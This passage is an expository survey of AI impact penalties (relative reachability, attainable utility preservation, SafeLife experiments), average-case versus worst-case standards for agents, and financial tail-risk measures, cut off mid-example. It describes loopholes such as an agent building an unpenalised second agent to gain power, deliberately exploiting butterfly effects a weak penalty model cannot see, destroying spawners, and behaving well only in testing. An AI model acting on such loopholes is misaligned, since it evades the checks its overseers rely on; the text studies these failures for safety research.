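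Now suppose the agent can make it rain in all 100 cities. It would have rained in about half of them anyway, so the expected number of differences is still 50. The penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer the email.

A rule against side effects can fail in a way that AI safety researchers call chaotic permissiveness. Since the agent will change everything whatever it does, the rule gives it no reason to avoid the changes that suit it. It could steer a hurricane towards a target with no extra penalty, because the air would have moved somewhere else anyway.

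A penalty based on probabilities does better. It is the sum, over all cities, of the absolute difference between the probability of rain after the action and the probability of rain after inaction.

| Action | Expected number of cities with different weather | Sum of the changes in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | 50 | 0 |
| Make it rain in one city | 50 | 0.5 |
| Make it rain in all 100 cities | 50 | 50 |

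Armstrong and Levinstein similarly treat an agent as having low impact if future events have nearly the same probability whether or not it acts. By contrast, Naiff and Goel's example of a penalty on billions of features is the expected size of the largest deviation in any feature. This compares outcomes, so one chaotic feature, such as next month's air pressure in Dhaka, could keep the penalty high for every action.

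Designers still have to decide which probabilities to compare. If an agent releases a poison that will kill 1,000 unknown people out of 8 billion, each person's risk rises by about one in 8 million. A penalty based on the largest change for any one person would barely increase unless it also included the total number of deaths. Comparing features one at a time can also miss a catastrophe. If an action linked the weather in the 100 cities so that it rained either everywhere or nowhere, the probability of rain in each city would still be one half, so the changes would sum to zero. But the chance of rain in all 100 at once would rise from less than one in 10³⁰ to one half. The shared warehouse agent is dangerous for the same reason. To detect such a change, the penalty has to include features of the whole system, such as the number of rainy cities or failed warehouses.

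### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Other penalties measure what the agent could still do after an action. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. Let R(y; x) be how easily the agent can get from state y to state x, defined as the highest expected value of γᴺ it can achieve, where N is the number of steps and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.59, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If s is the current state, b the baseline state and |S| the number of possible states, the penalty is

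(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

summed over every state x. It counts only losses of reachability.

Suppose there are ten states, four of which would be five steps away in the baseline. If the agent pushes a box into a corner and puts those four permanently out of reach, the penalty is 4 × 0.59/10, or about 0.24. If it only moves the box so that each of the four is six steps away, the penalty is about 0.02, a tenth as large.

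This works much less well in a chaotic environment. If the weather is chaotic, the agent can hardly ever return the world to an exact earlier state, so R is close to zero for nearly every state, both before and after any action. The penalty then shrinks towards zero, even for breaking a vase. A simpler version, which penalises the agent by 1 − R(s; b) for losing access to the baseline state, is close to its maximum whatever the agent does. Designers could define states more coarsely, for example by whether the vase is intact, but then they have to decide which details matter.

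Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals instead of states. The designer chooses n auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

(λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|,

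where λ sets its weight, as μ did above. Unlike relative reachability, it counts gains as well as losses, so the agent also has a reason not to acquire power. Naiff and Goel report a loophole that Armstrong found. The penalty concerns only what the agent itself can do, so the agent may be able to build a second agent, not under its control, that gains the power instead.

AUP should handle chaos better because Q is an expected value. If an email only replaces one random sequence of storms with another that has the same statistics, the agent can expect to achieve each auxiliary goal as well as before, so the penalty is zero. However, an expected value doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a small, certain loss. AUP treats an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying an ability worth 100 the same as one that is certain to reduce that ability's value by 0.01, because both change Q by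 0.01. AUP is therefore an average-case standard in the sense used earlier, but for the agent's side effects instead of its task.

### Butterfly effects on purpose

If a penalty leaves out butterfly effects because people can't predict them, an agent that can predict some of them could use them to get what it wants. People don't choose a different route to work to determine who gets born, but a far more capable agent might be able to exploit such small disturbances.

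One proposed remedy is to calculate the penalty with a weak world model that, like a human's, does not include butterfly effects. This would stop the penalty from reaching its maximum for every action, but it could also let the agent hide its influence. If the model that chooses actions can predict that a puff of air will move a storm, and the model that calculates the penalty can't, the agent can move the storm without penalty. A safer design would compare probabilities using everything the agent knows. The penalty would then include any effect the agent can deliberately bring about, because the agent knows how to change that effect's probability. Effects that the agent can't predict would still cancel out.

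The choice of baseline can undermine this as well. The controller of the logistic map described earlier kept x within about 0.002 of 0.75 by correcting it at every step. Each correction moves the next value by less than 0.01. If the controller then does nothing more, x could be almost anywhere about ten steps later, whether or not it made that correction. A penalty that compares each action with inaction, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards, will therefore measure only a small effect each time. Yet the whole plan holds x nearly constant when it would otherwise vary over its full range. To detect this, designers have to compare whole plans with inaction, but Naiff and Goel note that doing so brings back some of the incentive to undo earlier changes.

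### SafeLife

Early tests of impact penalties used small boards with only dozens of possible states and no randomness. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a more dynamic test based on the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce stable shapes, repeating patterns and long, complicated chain reactions. SafeLife adds an agent that can move around the grid and create or remove live cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells, but its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

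To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run the level once with the agent and once without it. They let each version continue for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished and record how often each type of cell occupies each location. The side-effect score measures how much cells would have to be moved, added or removed to turn one map of averages into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, moving it by five squares adds about 0.76, and adding or removing one adds 1. A random yellow region that the agent disturbs soon regrows with much the same averages, so it adds little to the score, whereas a destroyed green pattern stays missing and adds a lot. The method compares statistics instead of single outcomes, but only cell by cell.

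Wainwright and Eckersley trained their first agents only to earn points, and the agents became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on the task, but further training made them more efficient without making them safer. They walked through a fragile green pattern when it was easier to cross than a robust yellow one.

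Other agents paid a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels without spawners, this gave some protection, but a large penalty made the agents stop working. On levels with spawners, cells kept changing whatever the agents did, and the penalties outweighed the reward. When they could, these agents would destroy the spawners to stop them from creating new cells. Critics of the starting-state baseline had predicted this kind of interference.

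In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal unrelated to the task. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent then learned how well it could pursue this goal from different situations, before training on the real task with the AUP penalty.

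| Task | Reward, compared with an agent without the penalty | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% |

In the test with spawners, which is the most relevant to chaos, an agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward, while the AUP agent did its task and caused fewer than half the usual side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary goal is enough because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve.

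Turner and colleagues tested these small networks on the same levels used for training, and counted only damage to green cells, most of which stay put if nobody touches them. The experiment therefore shows that AUP can protect fragile things in noisy surroundings, but not that it can detect an agent that steers the noise. The results also depended on the penalty's weight, λ. At five times the usual value, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Naiff and Goel suggest starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent completes its task. But they warn that there may be no weight at which an agent is both useful and safe, and that people might not notice when they have lowered it too far, because the agent may foresee harm that people do not.

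## The case for judging an agent by its average results

No penalty on side effects is sure to make an agent both useful and safe, so people who want an agent's help may have to accept that it will sometimes do damage. The usual defence is that the agent does more good than harm overall. Set out in full, the argument for average-case acceptability is:

1. People can measure everything that matters about the outcomes on one scale, so gains can make up for losses.
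2. Each loss is limited, and those who suffer it can recover.
3. The agent makes many decisions with roughly independent results, and no single decision outweighs the rest.
4. People know the agent's average result.
5. Under these conditions, the agent's total result will almost certainly be close to its expected value times the number of decisions.
6. People should choose the option whose total will almost certainly be better.
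7. The expected value therefore settles whether the agent is acceptable.

Anyone who accepts a constraint on harming will doubt that gains to some people can always make up for losses to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how a ban on killing an innocent person applies to actions with a tiny risk of doing so, and attempts to cap each person's risk show how hard this question is to answer. The argument for judging by average results is stronger when the same people receive the gains and bear the losses. Later sections discuss whether losses are limited and whether anyone can know the average.

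### A million tasks

In the running example, a task yields +1, or −5,000 with probability 1 in 10,000. The mean is 0.4999 and the standard deviation is

√(0.9999 × 0.0001) × 5,001 ≈ 50.

Over n independent tasks, the mean total is 0.4999n and the standard deviation is about 50√n, so the total becomes more predictable relative to its size as n grows.

| Independent tasks | Mean total | Standard deviation | Probability of a net loss |
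|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,999 | about 5,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 49,990 | about 15,800 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 499,900 | about 50,000 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The agent ends a million tasks with a net loss only if it causes at least 200 catastrophes, twice the expected number. (A bell curve would put the probability of this even lower, at about 1 in 10²³, but it is inaccurate so far from the mean.)

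The law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that the agent's gains will cover its losses over a million tasks, but it doesn't prevent the catastrophes. The agent will almost certainly cause dozens of them, and on average 100. If each catastrophe hits a different customer, 100 people lose 5,000 each. The agent's gains are enough to compensate them all and leave about 500,000 over, but somebody has to arrange the compensation.

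### When all copies fail together

Now suppose that a million copies of the agent each do one task a day, and that a single hidden fault causes all the catastrophes. The fault affects every copy at once, on average on one day in 10,000. Each copy has the same odds as before, and the mean daily total is still 499,900. But the standard deviation rises from 50,000 to 50 million, and the probability of a net loss on any given day rises from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 10,000, with a loss of 5 billion when the fault occurs.

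The million tasks have become one gamble with stakes a million times as large. One bad day cancels the gains of 5,000 good days, or almost 14 years. The law of large numbers still applies to the days, but a net loss would become as unlikely as it was for a million independent tasks only after a million days, or about 2,700 years.

Partial dependence does much of the same damage, as in the earlier case of a million weakly correlated copies. If the results of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, then the total of n tasks is as spread out, relative to its mean, as the total of

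n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 1 in 1,000, a million tasks give no more safety in numbers than about 1,000 independent ones. Copies of an agent share their code and training, and often their instructions, so independence is probably the least realistic condition in the argument.

### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

Even when risks are independent, taking many is not obviously better than taking one. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take 100 such bets. The average gain from 100 bets is $5,000, and the chance of an overall loss is about 1 in 2,300, but the worst possible loss is $10,000.

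Samuelson called this reasoning a fallacy. Suppose the colleague maximises expected utility, where utility measures how good each outcome is for that person. Suppose also that the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to. After 99 tosses, whatever has happened, the colleague would prefer to skip the last one. So 99 tosses are better than 100, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to no tosses, which is best.

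The condition about every level of wealth is essential, as Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote. Take someone who counts each dollar below their present wealth as 2.5 times as important as each dollar above it. One toss has an expected utility of

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

so this person refuses. Two tosses yield +$400, +$100 or −$200 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and the expected utility is

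¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25.

This person accepts two tosses without committing a fallacy. Samuelson's proof doesn't apply because the person would refuse a single toss only when their wealth is near its starting level.

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, concludes that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". The main exception is people whose utility falls exponentially, or faster, as their losses grow. Someone with an exponential utility function accepts a sequence of identical independent bets only if they would accept a single one. In the running example, they refuse one task, and therefore a million, if each loss of 5,000 makes a further unit of loss more than about 3.5 times as bad. That may seem reasonable for one catastrophe, but it implies that after ten, a further unit of loss would be almost 300,000 times as bad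 as at the start.

In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) defends a version of Samuelson's claim for people who become less averse to risk as they grow richer, as economists usually assume people do. With one common utility function, a person needs at least $401 in wealth to accept one of Samuelson's tosses but $1,103 to accept eleven, so adding more good bets can make an offer less attractive. The higher threshold mostly reflects the need to survive the worst case, because eleven losses would cost $1,100 and losing everything is infinitely bad in Whelan's model. The dispute therefore depends largely on how bad the biggest losses are, which the argument's condition of limited and recoverable losses is meant to settle.

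Samuelson also explained when there is safety in numbers. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, but if it divides the same ships among more owners, each owner's risk falls. By the same reasoning, the colleague should have asked for 100 tosses at $2 against $1. Similarly, giving an agent more tasks adds risks, but spreading the harm from each catastrophe over many people reduces the share each person bears.

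### Choosing policies instead of single actions

Few people face the same gamble a hundred times, so it is unclear why the long run should guide a single choice. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, answers with an example. A disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But if health agencies faced 100 independent cases like this, always choosing the risky response would have about a 97% chance of saving more lives than always choosing the safe one.

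Zhao argues that nearly everyone facing a long series of decisions, even very different ones, would prefer to take the option with the higher expected value every time, provided that the risks are independent and no single decision has stakes that outweigh the rest. Someone who wants to follow this rule across the whole series but breaks it on each occasion seems unable to see how the choices add up.

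This link between the series and the single choice is easier to defend for an artificial agent than for a person, because the agent's makers choose a policy once and then apply it many times. But applying the same policy many times also makes the outcomes less likely to be independent. Zhao points out that if one coin toss decided all the cases together, nobody who refused the single gamble would accept the series. Zhao also excludes actions that violate moral constraints, including constraints on imposing risks of harm, so the argument does not cover an agent that endangers people in a way those constraints forbid.

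### Stochastic dominance under background noise

Another defence of judging by averages doesn't require a long run. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Anyone who prefers better outcomes to worse ones has reason to choose a dominant option, whatever their attitude to risk.

Taken alone, one task by the agent in the running example doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to reach a value of 0 and the agent has only a 99.99% chance of reaching it. But suppose that people care about a larger total, such as all the good in the world, and that they are very uncertain about the rest of it. Call the rest Z. For any level x, a gain of 1 lifts the total to x if Z was less than 1 below it. A loss of 5,000 drops the total below x if Z was less than 5,000 above it. The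 agent therefore makes it more likely that the total reaches x if

0.9999 × P(x − 1 ≤ Z < x) > 0.0001 × P(x ≤ Z < x + 5,000).

If Z is spread so widely that all values in this range are about equally likely, the left side is twice the right, because the agent's expected gain of 1 per task is twice its expected loss of 0.5. The inequality is hardest to satisfy far down the lower tail, where values above x are much more likely than values below it. Suppose Z has a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as e^(−|z|/s) on both sides of the centre. Once s exceeds about 4,000 (a standard deviation of about 5,600), the inequality holds at every level, so a single task dominates doing nothing.

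Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) proved in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if X and Y have finite means and the mean of X is higher, then some noise Z, independent of both, makes X + Z stochastically dominate Y + Z. The converse also holds, so no independent noise can make the option with the lower mean dominant. For gambles in general, Z must be unbounded, and its tails must be thick enough that the mean of e^(tZ) is infinite for some number t. A bell curve's tails are too thin, but a mixture that is 99% bell curve can have thick enough tails. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, Pomatto and colleagues construct a suitable Z with a standard deviation of about $3,500.

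Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, found the same effect independently and makes it the basis of a theory of choice, on which an option is permissible unless another stochastically dominates it. Tarsney's conditions for making the option with the higher mean dominant are:

- the value of the option and the background value add up to the total;
- the background value is independent of which option someone chooses and of how it turns out;
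- the background distribution has tails that fall no faster than exponentially;
- the background is spread widely enough, compared with the range of the options' possible results.

When these conditions hold, dominance comes close to maximising expected value. In one of Tarsney's examples, an action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25. If someone is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of its average, and its distribution has exponential tails, the action dominates doing nothing once p is above about 0.2523.

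A chaotic world seems to supply such noise, since an action's foreseeable effects are tiny compared with everything else that will happen. The noise is certainly large enough, but it is less clear whether its tails have the right shape. Greaves's random walk, the sum of a million small independent differences, is bounded and close to a bell curve, so it does not meet the conditions. This may matter little in practice. With bell-curve noise whose standard deviation is a million units, the agent in the running example improves the odds at every level except those about 250 standard deviations below the average. Someone would have to care about extremely improbable outcomes to reject the agent for that reason.

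The independence condition is a more serious problem. An agent that fails mostly during wars or financial crises violates it, because its losses come when the rest of the world is already doing badly. So does a catastrophe that changes the whole world's prospects, because the background value then depends on how the agent's action turned out. The noise also helps only those who judge by the total. Uncertainty about distant centuries makes no difference to a company that goes bankrupt after losing 5,000 units.

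When a catastrophe is very rare, it also takes much more background noise to make the task dominant. If the agent's loss were 5 million instead of 5,000, and its probability 1 in 10 million, the mean would be about the same, but a Laplace background would have to be about 1,000 times as wide. Tarsney regards this as an advantage because it lets people decline gambles whose appeal depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. It also lets them decline to use an agent whose average looks good only because its enormous losses are so improbable.

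When two options have the same mean, variance can still break the tie. Pomatto and colleagues show that suitable noise makes the option with the lower variance better for everyone who is averse to risk. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends this pattern to options whose variances are also equal, where the advantage goes to the one whose extreme results lie more on the side of gains. On this view, people should judge an agent first by its average result, then by the variance of its results, and only then by the shape of the tail.

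### When the stakes are low

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of guarantee people might want from a trained system. An average-case guarantee means the system performs well on average in situations like those it was trained on. A worst-case guarantee rules out unacceptably bad failures, including improbable ones and those in unfamiliar situations. If a powerful system can quickly do irreversible damage, the average-case guarantee is not enough.

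It can be enough when the stakes are low, which in Christiano's sense means that people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes them to notice a problem, collect new data and retrain the system. Suppose an agent makes n decisions while its circumstances change m times, and that after each change it makes at most k bad decisions before people correct it. If each bad decision costs at most H, the average cost per decision is at most

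mkH/n.

For example, suppose there are ten changes with ten bad decisions each, or 100 bad decisions in a million. If each bad decision loses 5 units, the average loss is only 0.0005 per decision. With a loss of 5,000 units each, the average rises to 0.5, half of the +1 that the agent in the running example gets for a successful task.

Whether the stakes are low depends on who uses that agent. One catastrophe costs 1% of what the agent is expected to earn in a million tasks, but ten times what it is expected to earn in 1,000. A large company that retrains the agent after every million tasks could treat a catastrophe as a routine expense, but a small firm could not. For either user, retraining can't correct harm that nobody notices or traces to the agent, and it comes too late if all copies do the damage before anyone can react.

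### Quantilizers

People already accept the risks of ordinary conduct, including its unforeseeable effects. Quantilizers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, are a way to extend that acceptance to an agent. Let γ(a) be the probability that a trusted base behaviour, such as a competent human clerk's, would produce action a. The agent ranks the possible actions by how well they serve its goal and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks one at random, with probability proportional to γ.

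Each action that remains is 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action has a probability of zero. So if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the expected harm of action a, which cannot be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base behaviour. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why, so the harm can include effects that no one could foresee.

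Suppose a clerk causes a catastrophe once in a million tasks. An agent that chooses from the best 1% of the clerk's actions causes one at most once in 10,000 tasks, the rate in the running example. At 5,000 units per catastrophe, the expected loss per task is 0.005 for the clerk and at most 0.5 for the agent. The agent is sure to be worth using, on average, if its choices gain at least 0.495 more per task than the clerk's, catastrophes aside. Choosing from a smaller fraction q of the clerk's actions allows better choices but raises the maximum catastrophe rate.

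The bound also becomes much weaker if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. If the harm depends on how ten steps combine, and q is 0.1 for each, the factor in the bound is 10¹⁰ instead of 10. The agent can avoid this by choosing whole plans from the base behaviour, but good plans may then be rare. The cost c(a) measures what an action does while everyone else behaves as usual. One clerk who sells a company's shares at noon does little harm, but a million agents that all rank this action highest could crash the market. Ordinary conduct is acceptable partly because different people do different things, and quantilizers can remove that variety.

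### The demand for worst-case guarantees

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) calls average-case analysis "a dangerous comfort" for highly capable AI. Yao counts an agent as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any possible input. A capable agent searches for ways to achieve its goal rather than meeting situations at random, and if that goal is slightly wrong, the search may lead it to exactly the rare cases in which its safeguards fail. It might also behave well in tests and badly afterwards, which would make its average in testing a poor guide to its average in use.

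The faster an agent makes decisions, the more often it will cause rare catastrophes. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions does so about every 11.6 days. At the same speed, the agent in the running example would cause a catastrophe every ten seconds on average and still earn about 500 units a second. If a unit is worth $100, each catastrophe loses $500,000, and few people would tolerate such a loss every ten seconds, even from a profitable system.

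Yao then argues that nobody can meet the worst-case standard. For sufficiently flexible systems, checking every input belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. This result covers arbitrary systems, so it doesn't rule out building a particular system that people can check. Yao also claims that safe policies make up a vanishing share of all possible ones. But they were rare, not vanishing, in Yao's own sample of 50,000 random policies, where 0.372% had a probability of harm below 1%.

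If Yao is right that no highly capable agent can pass, the standard permits none of them, much as the strict constraint on harming forbids the hermit to garden. Yao accepts that developers would have to limit what their systems can do, find new methods or rely on statistics. Yao's own account of society's tolerance for risk also stops short of a worst-case standard. It requires that

F × N^α ≤ k,

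where F is the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill N people, k is a constant and α is at least 1. If α is 1, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 1,000 times as rare as one that kills a single person, so both add the same expected number of deaths. This is average-case reasoning. If α is 2, the larger accident must be a million times as rare, which is much stricter but still allows it to happen.

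Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes the more moderate demand that the evidence for a safety claim be stronger when possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse, because a good average can hide a few extreme failures when losses have a heavy tail. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie uses this figure only as an analogy, because AI researchers lack the accident records and stable conditions needed to make such a number meaningful. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe.

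In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results, all in robustness and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). None cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is too small to show how common these practices are, and Navaie alone classified the papers.

Searching for failures is also slow. Christiano gives an example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so finding the 30th would take 34 years, and failures that the search never reached may still occur in the world. He therefore concentrates on failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and hopes that ruling these out is easier than ruling out every ordinary mistake.

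Searching for failures is useful even to someone who cares only about the average. The agent in the running example has a mean of +0.5 only if the tasks that make it fail come up by chance. An attacker who knew how to trigger the failure could reduce that mean to zero by supplying only about one task in 10,000.

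## Measures of tail risk

Banks and insurers use several standards that fall between requiring a good average and requiring a guarantee against every catastrophe. Each reduces the distribution of possible results to one number, and a user or regulator can set a limit on that number. For the agent in the running example, which gains 1 on most tasks and loses 5,000 on one in 10,000, these numbers range from a small gain to a loss of 5,000.

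### The measures and the running example

Let L be the loss on a task. It is −1 when the task succeeds, because a negative loss is a gain, and 5,000 when it ends in catastrophe. The expected loss is the mean with its sign reversed, −0.4999. The worst case is the largest possible loss, 5,000, however unlikely it is.

A chance constraint limits the probability of losing more than a tolerated amount ℓ:

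P(L > ℓ) ≤ α.

If ℓ is zero and α is 1%, the agent passes easily, because it has a loss on only 0.01% of tasks. It would pass by the same margin if the loss from a catastrophe were 5 billion.

Value at risk (VaR) uses the same inequality but fixes the probability and solves for the loss. VaR at tail fraction α is the smallest ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ α. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, interpret it as the smallest reserve that keeps the probability of a shortfall at or below α. The agent's 1% VaR is −1, which is a gain of 1. It stays at −1 for every tail fraction down to 0.01% and jumps to 5,000 for any smaller fraction.

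In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) proves that choosing the action with the best VaR is equivalent to preparing for the worst situation in a well-chosen set with total probability at least 1 − α. This explains the agent's good score, because a set that covers 99% of tasks can leave out all the catastrophes.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, contrast it with VaR, which is the minimum loss in those cases. Among 10,000 tasks with one catastrophe, the worst 1% are the catastrophe and 99 successes, so the agent's 1% CVaR is

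(5,000 − 99)/100 = 49.01.

Two common shortcuts give the wrong answer here because the results take only two values. One averages every loss at least as large as the VaR, which includes all the tasks and gives −0.5. The other averages only the losses larger than the VaR and gives 5,000. Acerbi and Tasche's definition averages exactly the worst fraction α of results, including ordinary results where needed to make up that fraction.

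CVaR weights all the cases in the tail equally and ignores the rest. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) introduced spectral measures, which allow other weights. A spectral measure is a weighted average of the results, with weights that add up to 1 and never increase as the results improve. One such measure is half the expected loss plus half the 1% CVaR, which comes to about 24 for the agent.

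Entropic risk uses an exponential to make large losses count for more:

(1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)],

where γ sets the degree of risk aversion. It approaches the expected loss as γ shrinks to zero and the worst case as γ grows. For the agent, it is −0.35 at γ = 0.0001, about 14 at γ = 0.001 and about 4,079 at γ = 0.01.

| Measure | What it gives | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | average loss over all tasks | −0.5 |
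| Probability of catastrophe | share of tasks with a loss above the limit | 0.01% |
| 1% VaR | smallest loss in the worst 1% of tasks | −1 |
| 1% CVaR | average loss in the worst 1% of tasks | 49 |
| Spectral, half mean and half CVaR | average loss with extra weight on the worst 1% | 24 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.001 | average loss with exponential weight on large losses | 14 |
| Worst case | largest possible loss | 5,000 |

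Doing nothing has a loss of zero on every measure. Someone who compares the agent with doing nothing will therefore accept the agent if they use expected loss or VaR, and reject it if they use any of the last four measures in the table.

Whether the agent passes also depends on what counts as one case. Over a million independent tasks, its average total in the worst 1% of runs (the 1% CVaR) is a gain of about 360,000, so it passes easily by this standard. But if a million copies share one hidden fault, as in the earlier example, the 1% CVaR of a day's total is a loss of 49 million. The distribution for a single task is the same either way, so a tail measure can reveal shared faults only if people apply it to the total over all copies, for a period long enough to matter to those who bear the losses.

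### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ρ should have. For any losses L and M:

1. Monotonicity: if L is never greater than M, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M).
2. Translation invariance: adding a certain loss c to L adds c to the risk.
3. Positive homogeneity: multiplying L by a positive number h multiplies the risk by h.
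4. Subadditivity: ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M).

Subadditivity means that combining two risks never makes them worse than the sum of the two. VaR lacks this property. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. At the 95% level (a tail fraction of 5%), each loan has a VaR of 0, because 4% is less than 5%. But the chance that at least one loan fails is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%,

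so the two loans together have a VaR of 100. If the bank lent twice as much to a single borrower instead, its VaR would be 0, although its largest loss would be just as big and 25 times as likely. The 5% CVaR ranks the choices sensibly. It is 80 for each loan, 103 for the two together and 160 for the single large loan.

The same flaw would matter to the company that chose between separate software for its 1,000 warehouses and one shared agent. The 1% VaR is 4 failed warehouses a year with separate software and 0 with the shared agent, because the agent fails only once in 1,000 years. A manager who relied on VaR would therefore choose the shared agent, even though every warehouse can fail at once under it. The 1% CVaR is about 4.4 warehouses for the separate software and 100 for the shared agent.

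Acerbi proved that a weighted average of sorted results is coherent only if it never gives a better result more weight than a worse one. VaR fails this condition because it puts all its weight on a single result and none on anything worse. Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a measure of risk.

Positive homogeneity is harder to defend. Föllmer and Weber point out that it makes an acceptable risk acceptable at any size, which they consider questionable. Entropic risk lacks this property. At γ = 0.0001, one copy of the agent has a risk of −0.35, which is acceptable, but ten copies that always fail together have a combined risk of about 136, which is not. CVaR would be ten times as large, as if losing 50,000 at once were no worse than losing 5,000 on ten separate occasions. If the larger loss would ruin the people who bear it, entropic risk is the better measure.

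Entropic risk also has the drawback that it adds up across independent tasks, so a million of them have a million times the risk of one. At γ = 0.001, their entropic risk is equivalent to a loss of about 14 million, although the agent is almost certain to end up several hundred thousand ahead.

### CVaR as a minimum and as a maximum

To average the worst cases, one seems to need to know first where the tail begins. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoid this with a formula that finds the VaR and the CVaR together:

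CVaR = min over z of { z + (1/α) E[max(L − z, 0)] }.

One can think of z as a reserve that the user sets aside. Each unit of reserve costs 1, and each unit of loss beyond the reserve costs 1/α, or 100 when α is 1%. For the agent, z = 0 gives a total of 100 × 0.0001 × 5,000 = 50. Lowering z to −1, the VaR, gives

−1 + 100 × 0.0001 × 5,001 = 49.01,

and lowering it any further raises the total steeply. The formula contains only an ordinary average, so a program can estimate it from samples and adjust an agent's behaviour to reduce it, which is how researchers train agents with CVaR.

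The same number is also a maximum. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. CVaR is the highest expected loss the adversary can produce. With α at 1%, the adversary raises the probability of a catastrophe from 0.01% to 1%, and the expected loss becomes

0.01 × 5,000 − 0.99 × 1 = 49.01.

If an agent's 1% CVaR is acceptable, its average would still be acceptable if its makers had underestimated the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of up to 100. Quantilizers rely on the same limit on how much probabilities can increase. If a quantilizer picks from the best fraction q of a clerk's actions, its expected harm cannot exceed the CVaR of the clerk's harm at tail fraction q.

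Entropic risk has a similar interpretation. The adversary may choose any probabilities that keep impossible outcomes impossible, but faces a penalty that grows as the chosen probabilities move away from the original ones.

### Plans that an agent will abandon

CVaR causes trouble when an agent makes a series of decisions. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a small example, in which an agent wants the best possible average in its worst 10% of cases. Its first step has a 90% chance of yielding 2. Otherwise the agent reaches a fork, where it can accept 0 or take a gamble with a 90% chance of yielding 1 and a 10% chance of yielding −2.

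Before the first step, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those in which it reaches the fork. If it plans to gamble there, its average in those cases is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7,

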